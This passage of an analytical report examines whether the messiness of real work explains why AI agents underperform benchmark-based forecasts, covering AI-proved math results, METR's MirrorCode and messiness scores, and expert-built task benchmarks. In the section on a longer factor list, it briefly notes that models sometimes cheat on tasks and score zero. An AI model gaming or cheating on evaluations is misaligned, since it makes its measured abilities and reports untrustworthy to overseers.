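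The table shows what to expect under each view in its pure form. The same-trend view explains the least about causes, so some of its entries are compatible with the other views. For example, a firm that connects an AI to its records might remove part of a handicap that had been constant for years.

| Question | Separate-difficulty view | Same-trend view | Missing-context view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well will AI do on problems that are hard but exactly stated? | Very well, with little benefit to messy work | Increasingly well, with messy work following after a lag | Very well, because the statement contains all the facts |
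| What does messiness do at a fixed task length? | Lowers success, even when the agent has all the facts | Lowers success by a roughly constant handicap | Lowers success for agents and uninformed people alike |
| What happens when someone supplies the context? | Agents improve a little, but poor judgement remains | The handicap may shrink, but the rate of growth stays the same | Most of the gap disappears |
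| How does performance on messy work change over time? | It grows more slowly than on clean tests | It grows at the same rate as on clean tests | It depends largely on how much information and feedback people give the AI |

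## Problems that are hard but exactly stated

All three views predict that AI will do well on problems that are very hard or very long but exactly stated. If it did badly on them, difficulty and length might be enough to explain why agents disappoint at work, and there would be little reason to blame messiness. Contest problems test this prediction only weakly, because they take a few hours at most and an examiner already has the answers. Two better tests came in 2026, when AI systems solved well-known open problems in mathematics and Epoch AI and METR gave agents programming tasks that would take an engineer weeks.

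### Open problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, highlights a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. Another manuscript gives a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, compared with n^3 for the schoolbook method. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost every result. Some of the results are substantial progress on a problem rather than a full solution.

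TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on about 9% of them. An exact statement doesn't make a problem easy for AI, since the model failed on more than nine in ten of these. But it succeeded on several hundred problems that specialists hadn't been able to solve, so great difficulty alone doesn't stop it.

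### A hypothesis from 1999

A result from later that month, on a puzzle called 3-SAT, shows in detail what the model had to work with. The puzzle has a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting satisfies every rule. With three switches and two rules, "A on, B on or C on" and "A off, B off or C off", six of the eight possible settings work. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches have 1,024, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many practical problems in scheduling and chip design can take this form.

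Known shortcuts avoid trying every setting, but the time they take still grows exponentially. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this growth is unavoidable. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) defines their exponential time hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of switches. A better algorithm might lower the exponent, but not below a fixed fraction of n.

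On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that breaks this limit. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.75 when n is 2^64, 0.5 when n is 2^256, and about 0.06 when n is 2^65536. The O stands for a constant multiplier, which doesn't change the outcome. For any proposed c, the exponent eventually falls below cn, so the hypothesis is false.

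Anthropic refuted it too. Its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) (o(n) means anything that grows more slowly than n) briefly recounts the discovery. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

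The problem statement and the way to check a proof were both fixed before either model began. The statement had not changed in 27 years. Both companies put their proofs into Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language and accepts or rejects the whole. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked OpenAI's version and found that it correctly states a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

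Nobody had settled the answer or the method in advance. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists couldn't be completely confident that a stronger form of the hypothesis and similar assumptions were true, but probably wouldn't disprove them soon. On some related questions, experts tended to expect the wrong answer. One such question is whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier, which says it is "widely believed" that no algorithm can answer this in far fewer than n² steps. AI refuted that conjecture too in October 2026, although a model that merely repeated specialists' opinions would have predicted failure.

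This case shows that a problem can be well posed without being a contest problem. An olympiad contestant can count on a short solution existing, but no one could have given the models that assurance. The models also couldn't have found the solution in their training data, whereas one of Witkin's objections to METR's tasks was that models could have. So AI's advantage on exactly stated problems doesn't depend on someone having already solved them.

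OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced in September 2026, is less useful evidence on this point because the origin of its central idea is disputed. The problem asks whether the standard equations for the motion of fluids always have smooth solutions. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* calls it, in its simplest terms, "a yes or no question". OpenAI's agents showed that the answer is no by constructing a vortex in which the speed becomes infinite, and Lean certified the proof. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this, and Lean's certification can't settle the dispute because it shows only that the proof is correct.

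The 3-SAT proof also met its stated requirement but not others that people cared about. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could store such a puzzle. This isn't a defect in the proof, because the hypothesis is only about what happens as n grows without limit, but the algorithm wouldn't help a manager who had asked for faster scheduling software.

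Readability was another such requirement. Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, and the team prepared a clearer one before publication. A working group plans to write a proof that people can follow in full. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later. Anthropic lists the extent of human understanding of its own paper as "some parts". The models may be poor at explaining their proofs, as the separate-difficulty view would suggest. It is equally possible that nobody asked them to write for human readers, since a proof that Lean accepted was enough.

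### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Rein (2026) announced MirrorCode for METR in April. Unlike the proofs, which test difficulty, it tests the length of a task by requiring an agent to rebuild an existing piece of software without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include compression tools, interpreters and software for biologists.

The agent can run the original program on any input, as often as it likes, and see the output. It also has the documentation and a set of example tests, but no internet access. Epoch AI says the program, documentation and tests together form "a precise specification". The agent then designs and writes its own version, and can use a tool at any time to score its code against the visible tests. At the end, a program runs the agent's code on a separate machine without the original and compares its output with the original's, character by character.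 On average, 34% of the tests are ones the agent has never seen, so memorising the visible answers isn't enough. A task counts as solved only if the code passes every test.

This is about as well posed as a long task can be. An agent that wonders what the original program does with an empty file can run the program on one and find out in a second. Such answers are always available and never change, whereas an analyst who is unsure which currency the directors expect has to find someone who knows, and may get two different answers. The agent still has to think of the question, so the task requires some skill at gathering information.

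Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands that biologists use to handle evolutionary trees. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or 5 to 42 times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably with its usual tasks. The comparison is loose because the human time is an estimate, and because a horizon describes success on half of many tasks, while gotree is a single task.

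The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure command for editing dates, so strictly the agent didn't solve the task. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, and most customers would probably agree. Large programs have difficulty meeting the rule that every test must pass. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 2,001 only about 14% of the time. Exact grading can therefore understate how useful a long piece of work is, though it can also overstate usefulness, as with the 3-SAT algorithm.

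The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the best score on the benchmark, 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the benchmark's makers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar. Even with an exact specification, then, agents still fail when tasks are long and complex enough, but they fail at much greater lengths than on less carefully specified work, and those lengths are increasing.

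Several things besides the specification may have helped. The agent gets feedback from the visible tests throughout, which is important in its own right on the missing-context view. It also has a generous budget. Many programming benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per attempt, Epoch AI notes, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. And a toolkit with 40 commands may be partly a collection of smaller jobs. Epoch AI argues that rebuilding a program requires designing a structure for the whole and can't be done piece by piece the way a translation can. But once that structure exists, an agent can presumably add many commands one at a time, which makes the task easier to divide than METR's example of debugging a complex system.

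The models may also have relied on memory, because the target programs are open source and the original code was probably in their training data. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they apparently had memorised. It concludes that memory doesn't explain most of the results, though it can't rule out some effect. MirrorCode is good evidence that agents can do work that would take a person weeks, but weaker evidence about which of its conditions an employer would have to reproduce to get the same performance.

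### Research without a fixed target

If AI can often solve hard problems that are exactly stated, the natural comparison is with hard problems that are not. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tests agents on two such problems. The researchers chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but not yet published. They gave agents the central question of each paper, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work.

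The design avoids two weaknesses of earlier tests. Tasks that a program can score leave out open-ended research, and anonymous peer review, the usual alternative, is overloaded and inconsistent. The original authors know their question as well as anyone, and the agents couldn't have read the answers because the papers were unpublished.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. This split is informative because the agents, the week and the subject were the same for both kinds of work. Writing and running an experiment has a fairly clear standard of success, since the code either works or doesn't, but there is no such standard for deciding which experiment would answer the question. The split therefore favours the separate-difficulty view over the missing-context view,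 at least if the papers' authors were not relying on knowledge they had never written down.

Two papers are a very small sample, however, and the graders had their own answers in mind, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. If an able researcher from outside the team also made little progress in the same six days, the result would reflect the time limit more than the ability of AI.

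*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay on the same trial, attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgement, but says that more targeted training or better supporting software might overcome them. The researchers plan to repeat the trial regularly, which could show whether agents improve as fast at open-ended research as at engineering. The separate-difficulty and same-trend views disagree on this point. But each paper can be used only until it is made public, so every round will need new questions, and the researchers will have to judge whether these are as hard as the old ones.

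A research problem can also have an exact goal and still be hard because testing each idea takes a lot of time or computing power. For example, a company might ask an agent to invent a training method that raises a model's score on some test by a given amount. The goal is exact, but the agent can't quickly find out whether an idea works.

Lean can check a mathematical proof without any experiment, so a model can try and discard many ideas. But the only way to test a training method is to train a model with it. If a trial run cost $50, a budget of $5,000 would buy a hundred attempts, far too few for a systematic search. When Minsky said that well-defined problems are trivial in principle, he assumed that the solver could run the test as often as necessary.

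### Professional tasks that a program can grade

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun et al., 2026), a broader benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, gives a further reason to doubt that exact grading is enough. It aims to close the gap between success on benchmarks and effects on the economy. More than 250 experts contributed tasks modelled on their own work, across 55 branches of industry that don't involve physical labour. Every task has an outcome that can be checked objectively, without human judgement. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, one of its makers says he now thinks "first exam" would have been a better name, because he sees it as the first genuine attempt to benchmark what experts do.

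Exact grading is not enough for AI agents to do well on these tasks. In June 2026 they passed an average of 2.6% of the hardest ones, according to Miller (2026), in *Insights from UC Berkeley's Benchmark on AI Agent Performance*. Newer models do better on the benchmark as a whole. On a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate (38.2%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (34.2%) and GPT-6 Sol (32.2%). These figures are hard to compare over time because the task set changes. That leaderboard page lists 147 public tasks, while Snorkel AI gives 122 for version 1.1.

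Opus 5.5 scores 63.2% in the leaderboard's second column. If that column gives partial credit, and full marks for each task passed, the model earned about 40% of the marks on the tasks it failed. Agents would then be doing a fair amount of most tasks without finishing them to the required standard.

A well-posed problem needs a complete statement as well as exact grading. A task can be graded exactly even though its statement is incomplete, like the sales forecast scored against actual revenue. An expert who turns her own work into a test may leave out a convention that everyone in her trade takes for granted. The program will then grade the answer strictly by a standard the agent could not have known. Failures of this kind would support the missing-context view.

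Uneven training is another explanation. Kwa argued that companies can train a model on any task that a program can grade, but somebody has to build the tasks first. Mathematics and programming have supplied many such tasks for years, and most of the 55 industries presumably haven't. If this explanation is right, the agents are weak more because they lack practice than because the work is messy, and they should improve as companies build training tasks for more occupations.

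METR's older measurements show how much the subject can matter even when every task has a scoring rule. In July 2025, METR extended its time-horizon method to nine benchmarks in science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software. A model that could manage two hours of programming could therefore manage only one to three minutes of working through menus and forms on a screen, even though a form is rarely ambiguous and a program can easily check whether it is filled in correctly.

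The pass rates on Agents' Last Exam don't show how much of the failure comes from incomplete task statements and how much from missing skills. To separate the two, researchers could ask experts in the same occupation at other firms to attempt the tasks using only the written instructions and files the agents receive. If the experts also fail a task, its statement probably lacks something. If they succeed where an agent failed, the agent had the information it needed but couldn't do the work.

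## Scoring how messy a task is, and what the scores predict

On all three views, messiness should lower an agent's success at a given task length. Testing this requires a measure of how messy each task is, and METR made the most detailed attempt at one in 2025. Kwa and colleagues listed sixteen features that they thought were typical of real work and likely to affect how AI agents perform. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in METR's tasks, and a task's messiness score is the number present, from 0 to 16. They scored the hundred or so tasks that take a person at least a minute and left out the 66 that take a few seconds.

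The list came partly from watching agents fail. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, agents had to work out a hidden function, a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and every test of the function used up a scarce resource. Without an easy way to check their answers, agents often couldn't tell whether they had solved a task.

### Sixteen factors and one office request

The table describes the factors in plain words and shows how they apply to the manager's message from the first section, "Prepare the sales forecast for Thursday." In this example, an agent receives the message and has access to the firm's records and email.

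| Kind | A task gets a point if | Sales forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and checking | A program alone can't settle the score | 1 |
| | A result could meet every stated condition and still be useless for the implied purpose, and the grader looks out for this | 1 |
| | The scoring rule is partly hidden, which leaves the agent unsure what to aim for | 1 |
| | The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer as it works | 1 |
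| Cost of mistakes | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out | 0 |
| | The agent would find it hard to get back to the starting position | 0 |
| | A weak but qualified person would quite likely do permanent damage early on | 0 |
| Surroundings | Conditions that matter change even if the agent does nothing | 0 |
| | The agent can't easily tell whether it caused an effect | 0 |
| | An opponent or program takes advantage of weak play | 0 |
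| | The agent must coordinate with others, or run several processes, in real time | 0 |
| Information and origin | The agent must gather facts it couldn't know in advance | 1 |
| | Some unusual feature accounts for much of the difficulty | 0 or 1 |
| | The task is, or stands for, a whole real job that nobody has simplified | 1 |
| Changes to the agent | The agent must alter part of itself or build itself a new tool | 0 |
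| | The agent must permanently improve its own general performance | 0 |

The forecast scores 6 or 7, depending on how the rater treats the notice that the large customer gave in December. A rater who knew about the notice could award the point for an unusual feature that accounts for much of the difficulty, but one who had read only the manager's message would have no reason to. Even measuring messiness can therefore require inside knowledge.

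The rewritten request, with its attached file and formula, scores 0. It started as a real job, but METR gives no point for real-life origin if someone has deliberately cut the task down to an easier part.

Some of METR's definitions are stricter than they appear in the table. A task earns the point for permanent damage only if a person at the 20th percentile of those with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work. Ordinary limits on time and money don't count as scarce resources, but a fixed number of guesses does. A task with a partly hidden scoring rule earns a point only if this makes the best course of action uncertain. A question about the number of days in March 2022 doesn't earn one, even if the instructions leave out how it will be scored.

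The two factors about changes to the agent have little to do with how well a problem is posed, since an agent told to improve its own general performance may have clear instructions. The list also has no separate point for depending on a colleague. The forecast gets one point for gathering facts because it requires asking the salesperson about her customer, and a task that requires probing an unfamiliar program gets the same point.

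METR's tasks average 3.2 points and none scores above 8, so an ordinary office request comes near the top of their range. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

### What a point costs

Kwa and colleagues separate messiness from length by using the excess success rate, which is an agent's actual success rate on a task minus the rate its time-horizon curve predicts from the task's length. For example, o3's curve predicts a 63% success rate on a one-hour task. If o3 succeeds in four of eight attempts at a one-hour task, its excess success rate on that task is 50 − 63, or −13 percentage points.

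Models tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.38 between models' excess success rates, so tasks must have features besides length that make them easier or harder for AI in general.

To test whether messiness is one of them, they plotted excess success rate against messiness score for each task from HCAST, which supplied most of METR's longer tasks, and fitted a straight line. The slope is −0.081, so each extra messiness point goes with a drop of about 8 percentage points in success rate, relative to what length alone would predict. The R² is 0.251, so messiness scores account for about a quarter of the variation in excess success rate.

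If two tasks each take people an hour, but one has a messiness score of 3 and the other a score of 7, the success rate should be about 32 percentage points lower on the messier task (4 × 8.1). If o3 succeeds at the less messy task 63% of the time, as its curve predicts, it should succeed at the messier one about 31% of the time. On o3's curve, 31% is the success rate for tasks that take people about 4.6 hours, so four points of messiness lower the success rate here by as much as making the task 4.6 times as long. If horizons double every seven months, a constant handicap of that size would push a forecast date back by about 15 months.

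This example applies an average slope to a single model, and individual tasks vary widely around the line. According to one outside calculation, length accounts for about 48% of the variation in success among the HCAST tasks. If messiness accounts for a quarter of the remainder, together they account for about 61%. This figure is rough because the two percentages come from separate analyses, but it leaves much of the variation to other causes, such as the task's subject or the model's training data.

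Length may also predict success less well outside METR's collection. On SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success, even though price should roughly follow the hours a job takes. In his note for METR (2026), Kwa says he still doesn't know why. An excess success rate is only as reliable as the prediction from length, so METR's slope may not apply to a collection where length predicts little.

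Kwa and colleagues' paper also contains two definitions of excess success. With the plot that shows the slope, they define it as a difference, observed minus predicted. When they compare models with each other, they divide that difference by the predicted rate. Under the second definition, a slope of −0.081 would mean a loss of 8.1% of the predicted rate for each point, which is a smaller effect:

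| Task for o3 | Predicted from length | After four more points, if the slope is a difference | After four more points, if the slope is a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 63% | 31% | 43% |
| Eight hours | 22% | −10% | 15% |

The slope is probably a difference, since it is defined that way alongside the plot. But it can't apply to long tasks that o3 would rarely complete anyway, because a success rate of −10% is impossible. Kwa and colleagues say they use a straight line only to give a rough, intuitive idea of the size of the effect.

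### Tasks that score 12

The straight line fails even sooner for very messy work. Raising a one-hour task's messiness score from 3 to 12 would lower o3's success rate by 73 percentage points, from 63% to an impossible −10%.

A curve that can't go below zero avoids the impossible answer, but different curves still give different predictions. If each point lowers the odds of success by the same proportion, the fall from 63% to 31% over four points means dividing the odds by about 1.4 per point, and o3 would succeed about 8% of the time at 12 points. Alternatively, messiness might reduce success mostly in the first few points, because an agent that can cope with one hidden standard can usually cope with two. Success at 12 points might then be close to 31%. No task in METR's collection scores more than 8, so the data can't show which curve is right. Any prediction from the slope about how AI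 will do at writing research papers therefore depends on the choice of curve.

METR's collection also has too few examples of some factors to measure their effects. A program can score every task, so hardly any can get the point for needing a human grader. No task involves working with other autonomous agents, and only a handful involve an adversary. The slope must therefore come mostly from other factors, perhaps the need to gather information or the lack of a way to check an answer. The forecast gets one of its points because the manager will judge it herself, and we can learn almost nothing from METR's data about how much that point lowers an AI's chance of success.

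### Problems with the score

Every factor counts for one point, however much it matters, and one difficulty can be counted several times. A task that allows only three guesses at a password could score three points for that limit alone, because the guesses are scarce, the agent can't get them back, and a careless person may waste them all early on. In the sales forecast, by contrast, a fact that changes the answer by a fifth adds only one or two points. It would be better to estimate a weight for each factor, but sixteen weights are a lot to estimate from about a hundred tasks, especially when some factors hardly vary.

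Kwa and colleagues picked factors that they expected to make tasks harder and that they thought relevant to the performance of current models. They call the factors "at least somewhat adversarially selected", so the link between messiness and failure may look stronger than it should. They also warn that the scores will probably be less useful for predicting the performance of much older or much newer models. A new model might handle the features on the list but still fail on tasks with other features that nobody thought to include.

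The messiness score may not capture the need for new ideas. METR's novelty factor covers tasks with an unusual constraint, which an agent might handle with familiar methods. A task that requires a new scientific concept may have no such constraint, so it would not necessarily earn the point. Critics of METR's trend have raised this objection because many of the abilities they want to forecast, such as inventing better ways to build AI, depend on original thinking.

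Messiness is also hard to separate from length. Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks tend to take longer. They also found that very few short tasks had high messiness scores. Calculating excess success is supposed to remove the effect of length, but it works only if the curve fits well. Kwa and colleagues describe the fit as fairly good, with an abrupt drop in success between tasks that take seconds and those that take a minute or more. If the curve also predicts too much success on the longest tasks, the shortfall will look like an effect of messiness, because those tasks have the highest messiness scores.

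Memorization may make messiness seem to matter more than it does. If the HCAST tasks with published solutions are mostly clean puzzles, models may do well on them partly because the answers were in their training data. Comparing the slope of success rate against messiness score on public and private tasks would test this.

Given these problems, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Agents very probably did worse on the messier tasks in METR's collection than on equally long clean ones. The figure of 8 percentage points per point of messiness summarizes that collection, and an employer shouldn't use it to adjust expectations for a particular job.

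### Progress on the messier half

The slope describes success at one time, but forecasts depend on how fast success is rising. Kwa and colleagues therefore split the tasks into a cleaner half and a messier half and compared progress on each. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves. Success rates were lower in the messier half throughout, but they found no sign that progress there was much slower or had plateaued.

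This supports the same-trend view, but equal gains in percentage points don't always mean equal growth in time horizons. Moving from 55% to 95% success takes a much larger improvement than moving from 30% to 70%, because the last failures are usually the hardest to remove. The table gives two invented cases in which both halves gain 40 points. In both cases, the odds of success are assumed to equal the horizon divided by the task's length, which is roughly true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

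| | Cleaner tasks | Growth in horizon | Messier tasks | Growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 40% to 80% | 6 times | 5% to 45% | 16 times |
| Second case | 55% to 95% | 16 times | 30% to 70% | 5 times |

In the first case, the handicap from messiness is shrinking, and in the second it is growing. METR could fit separate time horizons to the two halves to see which is closer to the truth, but that would be difficult with so little data. Each half contains only about fifty tasks, and messy tasks are rarest among the short ones, so the comparison on tasks under an hour includes few of them. Kwa says in his note that METR did the least work needed for a robust main result, because making and timing tasks was so expensive, and that its data are insufficient for some analyses of subsets. He doesn't name the comparison by messiness as one of these.

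The messier half is also not very messy. The average score across all tasks is 3.2, so the dividing line is probably at about 3 points, and many tasks just above it would seem tidy to an office worker. Progress could be equally fast on tasks that score 2 and 5 but much slower on tasks that score 12.

Witkin bases his claim that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks on the same comparison. METR says its factors capture differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones, so he reasons that the messier half must be the better guide to what software engineers do. He adds that the benchmark would never have become so influential if METR had publicised that result instead.

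Witkin's first step is reasonable, but the 30% may reflect task length as well as messiness. The messier half contains more long tasks, and agents do badly on long tasks whether or not they are messy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. On the curve through those two points, its success rate falls to 30% at about two hours and 20 minutes. A group of tasks of about that length could therefore produce Witkin's figure even if messiness did no extra harm.

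The results for short tasks support this explanation. If success on the messier tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points, it must have reached at least 40%. So a ceiling of 30% can apply only to the messier half as a whole, including its long tasks, or to a version of the data without the latest models.

METR's comparison also covers only old models. It ends in May 2025, and Kwa says time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper first appeared. If messiness is a constant handicap, a model with six times the horizon of one that succeeds 30% of the time should succeed on about 72% of the same tasks, because the odds of success rise from 3 to 7 to 18 to 7. METR has since measured many newer models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, so it could test this prediction. A success rate still near 30% would be strong evidence for the separate-difficulty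 view.

Readers of Transformer, which published Witkin's essay, pressed him on how much people should learn from METR's graph. One argued that it clearly contains some information and asked him to predict exactly where the trend would fail. Witkin answered that the graph should not change anyone's mind at all. He accepts that AI is getting better at software engineering, but thinks METR's data are too noisy to show how fast.

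Given that answer, he can still cite the 30% as a rough measure of what models could do at the time, because a success rate on its own doesn't depend on the human times he distrusts. But working out how much of the failure comes from messiness means comparing tasks of equal length, which requires those times. Witkin's evidence shows that early models often failed at METR's messier tasks, but not that messiness was the main reason.

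### A longer list and newer models

In 2026, an analyst with support from METR tried a longer list of factors on newer models. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have, then rated the task on about 25 yes-or-no factors. Some resemble METR's, such as whether mistakes are easy to undo. Others include whether the agent can check its exact score with little effort, whether familiar methods are enough, whether people could divide the work, and whether the task is similar to ones AI companies use in training.

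The analyst compared these ratings with how much success differed from what task length predicted, averaged over two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6). The three factors the analyst had named as most promising before running the full analysis all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Among the other factors, only whether familiar methods were enough for the task predicted success in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three statistical measures.

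Testing many factors produces false alarms. If 25 unrelated factors had no effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag at least one 72% of the time. The analyst widened the margins of error to allow for this, which also made real effects harder to find. But few factors were significant even without the adjustment.

The analyst still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of task than others, and offers several explanations for the null result. METR's collection of automatically graded computing tasks may be too uniform. A yes-or-no rating loses a lot of detail. GPT-5.4 may have rated some tasks wrongly, and the analyst checked only a limited number of its ratings. The success rates also contain errors, because a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, and because some tasks rely on websites that have changed since people were timed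 on them. Several factors may also matter at once and overlap, in which case testing them one at a time can't separate their effects.

This last possibility could reconcile the null result with METR's slope. METR added its factors together, and the total can predict success even when the individual factors don't seem to. Suppose sixteen unrelated factors contribute equally to METR's R² of 0.251. Each would then explain about 1.6% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. With a hundred tasks, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction, so a study that tested these factors separately would usually find nothing.

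Newer models may instead have learned to handle the features that made tasks harder for older ones. Kwa and colleagues warned that their factors might work less well for later models. If so, the slope should shrink when METR repeats its original analysis on newer models. This test would take little work because the tasks' existing messiness scores can be reused. Until somebody does it, the null result is weak evidence that messiness has stopped mattering within METR's collection, and even weaker evidence about work outside it.

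After reading records of agents at work, the analyst's best guess is that two things explain most of the unevenness within such a collection. Models do well on tasks close to those in their training, and on tasks where they can keep improving a solution in small steps, though routine tasks don't require this. Both patterns may arise because models struggle to come up with new approaches. This guess fits Kwa's point about training on gradable tasks, but it rests on the same analyst's impressions, after statistical tests had failed to confirm it.

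### Later ways of scoring tasks

Other researchers have since replaced METR's yes-or-no ratings with graded ones. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover scientific findings and rates each task from 1 to 3 on three scales. The first scale measures how much the agent must break up or reframe the problem. The second is close to METR's factor about cause and effect. A task gets 1 on it if a simple comparison is enough, and 3 if a simple analysis would probably mislead and the agent needs carefully designed controls. The third measures how complex the measurements and analysis are. A task counts as hard if its three ratings add up to at least 7 out of 9.

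A graded scale partly solves METR's weighting problem, because a serious difficulty can count for more than a slight one. But the total is meant to approximate the effort needed for experimental design and analysis, so it mixes messiness with difficulty and length. The scale can help researchers choose a balanced set of tasks, but they can't use it to tell whether messiness lowers success on tasks of the same length.

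*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) applies a finer scale to tasks from people's jobs. It rates each task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how varied the inputs are, how often and how specifically the agent gets feedback, and how easily and faithfully a computer can simulate the task's surroundings. Another dimension runs from tasks with a mechanical check to those that depend on "contested professional judgment". In the sales forecast example, the rewritten request would be at the mechanical end, and the manager's original message would be well towards the judgment end.

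These ratings estimate how well AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, not how well agents do it now. They could still help decide between the separate-difficulty and same-trend views. If companies mainly improve their models on tasks that are easy to check and give frequent feedback, success should rise faster on the tasks rated easy to learn. Researchers would need to record the ratings before following several generations of models, because later ratings could reflect what the models had already learned.

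*Messier* (2026) tries to predict a task's difficulty from its text and, despite its name, does not study messiness. It covers 9,299 tasks from many benchmarks and estimates each task's difficulty from which agents solved it. It then uses a statistical model to try to predict that difficulty from the written instruction, either alone or with a description of the environment, the available actions and the correct answer.

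Predicting that each task is as difficult as the average for its benchmark gives a score of 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Using all the text about the task raises the score only to 0.508, so most of the predictive power comes from knowing which benchmark the task belongs to. With the differences between benchmarks removed, the instruction alone gives 0.263 and the full text 0.298, which is better than the baseline but far from accurate. Within a benchmark, the wording therefore provides some information about difficulty, but a person reading tasks before an agent attempts them should expect to misjudge many of them.

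### One task with scrambled file names

All these schemes compare separate tasks, which may differ in many ways besides their scores. Kwa and colleagues also changed part of one task and kept the rest the same. In the original, the agent had to search nested folders of documents for a particular fact. For example, the instructions asked how many tasks the best-performing agent had completed "according to the AR report", and the answer was four.

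For the messier version, the researchers replaced every folder name with a random number and gave the files meaningless names such as "final" and "my_file". They also removed the reference to the AR report and asked for the answer from one of the documents in the folder. They then compared agents' success on the two versions over about a hundred runs and timed people on both.

People took 24 minutes on the original and 53 minutes on the scrambled version, but o1's success rate was higher on the scrambled version, at 50% compared with 34%. o1's time horizon was 39 minutes. If its odds of success equal that horizon divided by the time people take, it should have succeeded about 62% of the time on the original and 42% on the scrambled version. The original was therefore much harder for o1 than expected from the time people took, and the scrambled version was slightly easier.

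This happened because the original instructions called the file "AR report", but its name was "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing and then guessed. When the instructions gave no name, it looked through the documents more generally and found the right one more often. A person who saw "ARA report" in a list of files would probably guess that it was the right one, so the original wording saved people time.

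This result comes from one task and one old model, and the difference may be partly luck. If the hundred runs were split evenly between the versions, chance alone would produce a gap of 16 percentage points or more about one time in ten. The records of o1's searches are stronger evidence for the explanation than the percentages are.

METR's sixteen factors would give the two versions nearly the same score. Both require the agent to gather information, so both earn that point, and the scrambled version might earn one more for an unusual feature. No factor covers a slightly wrong instruction, yet a missing letter in a file's name seems to have hurt o1 more on this task than scrambling all the names.

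## Incomplete and ambiguous instructions

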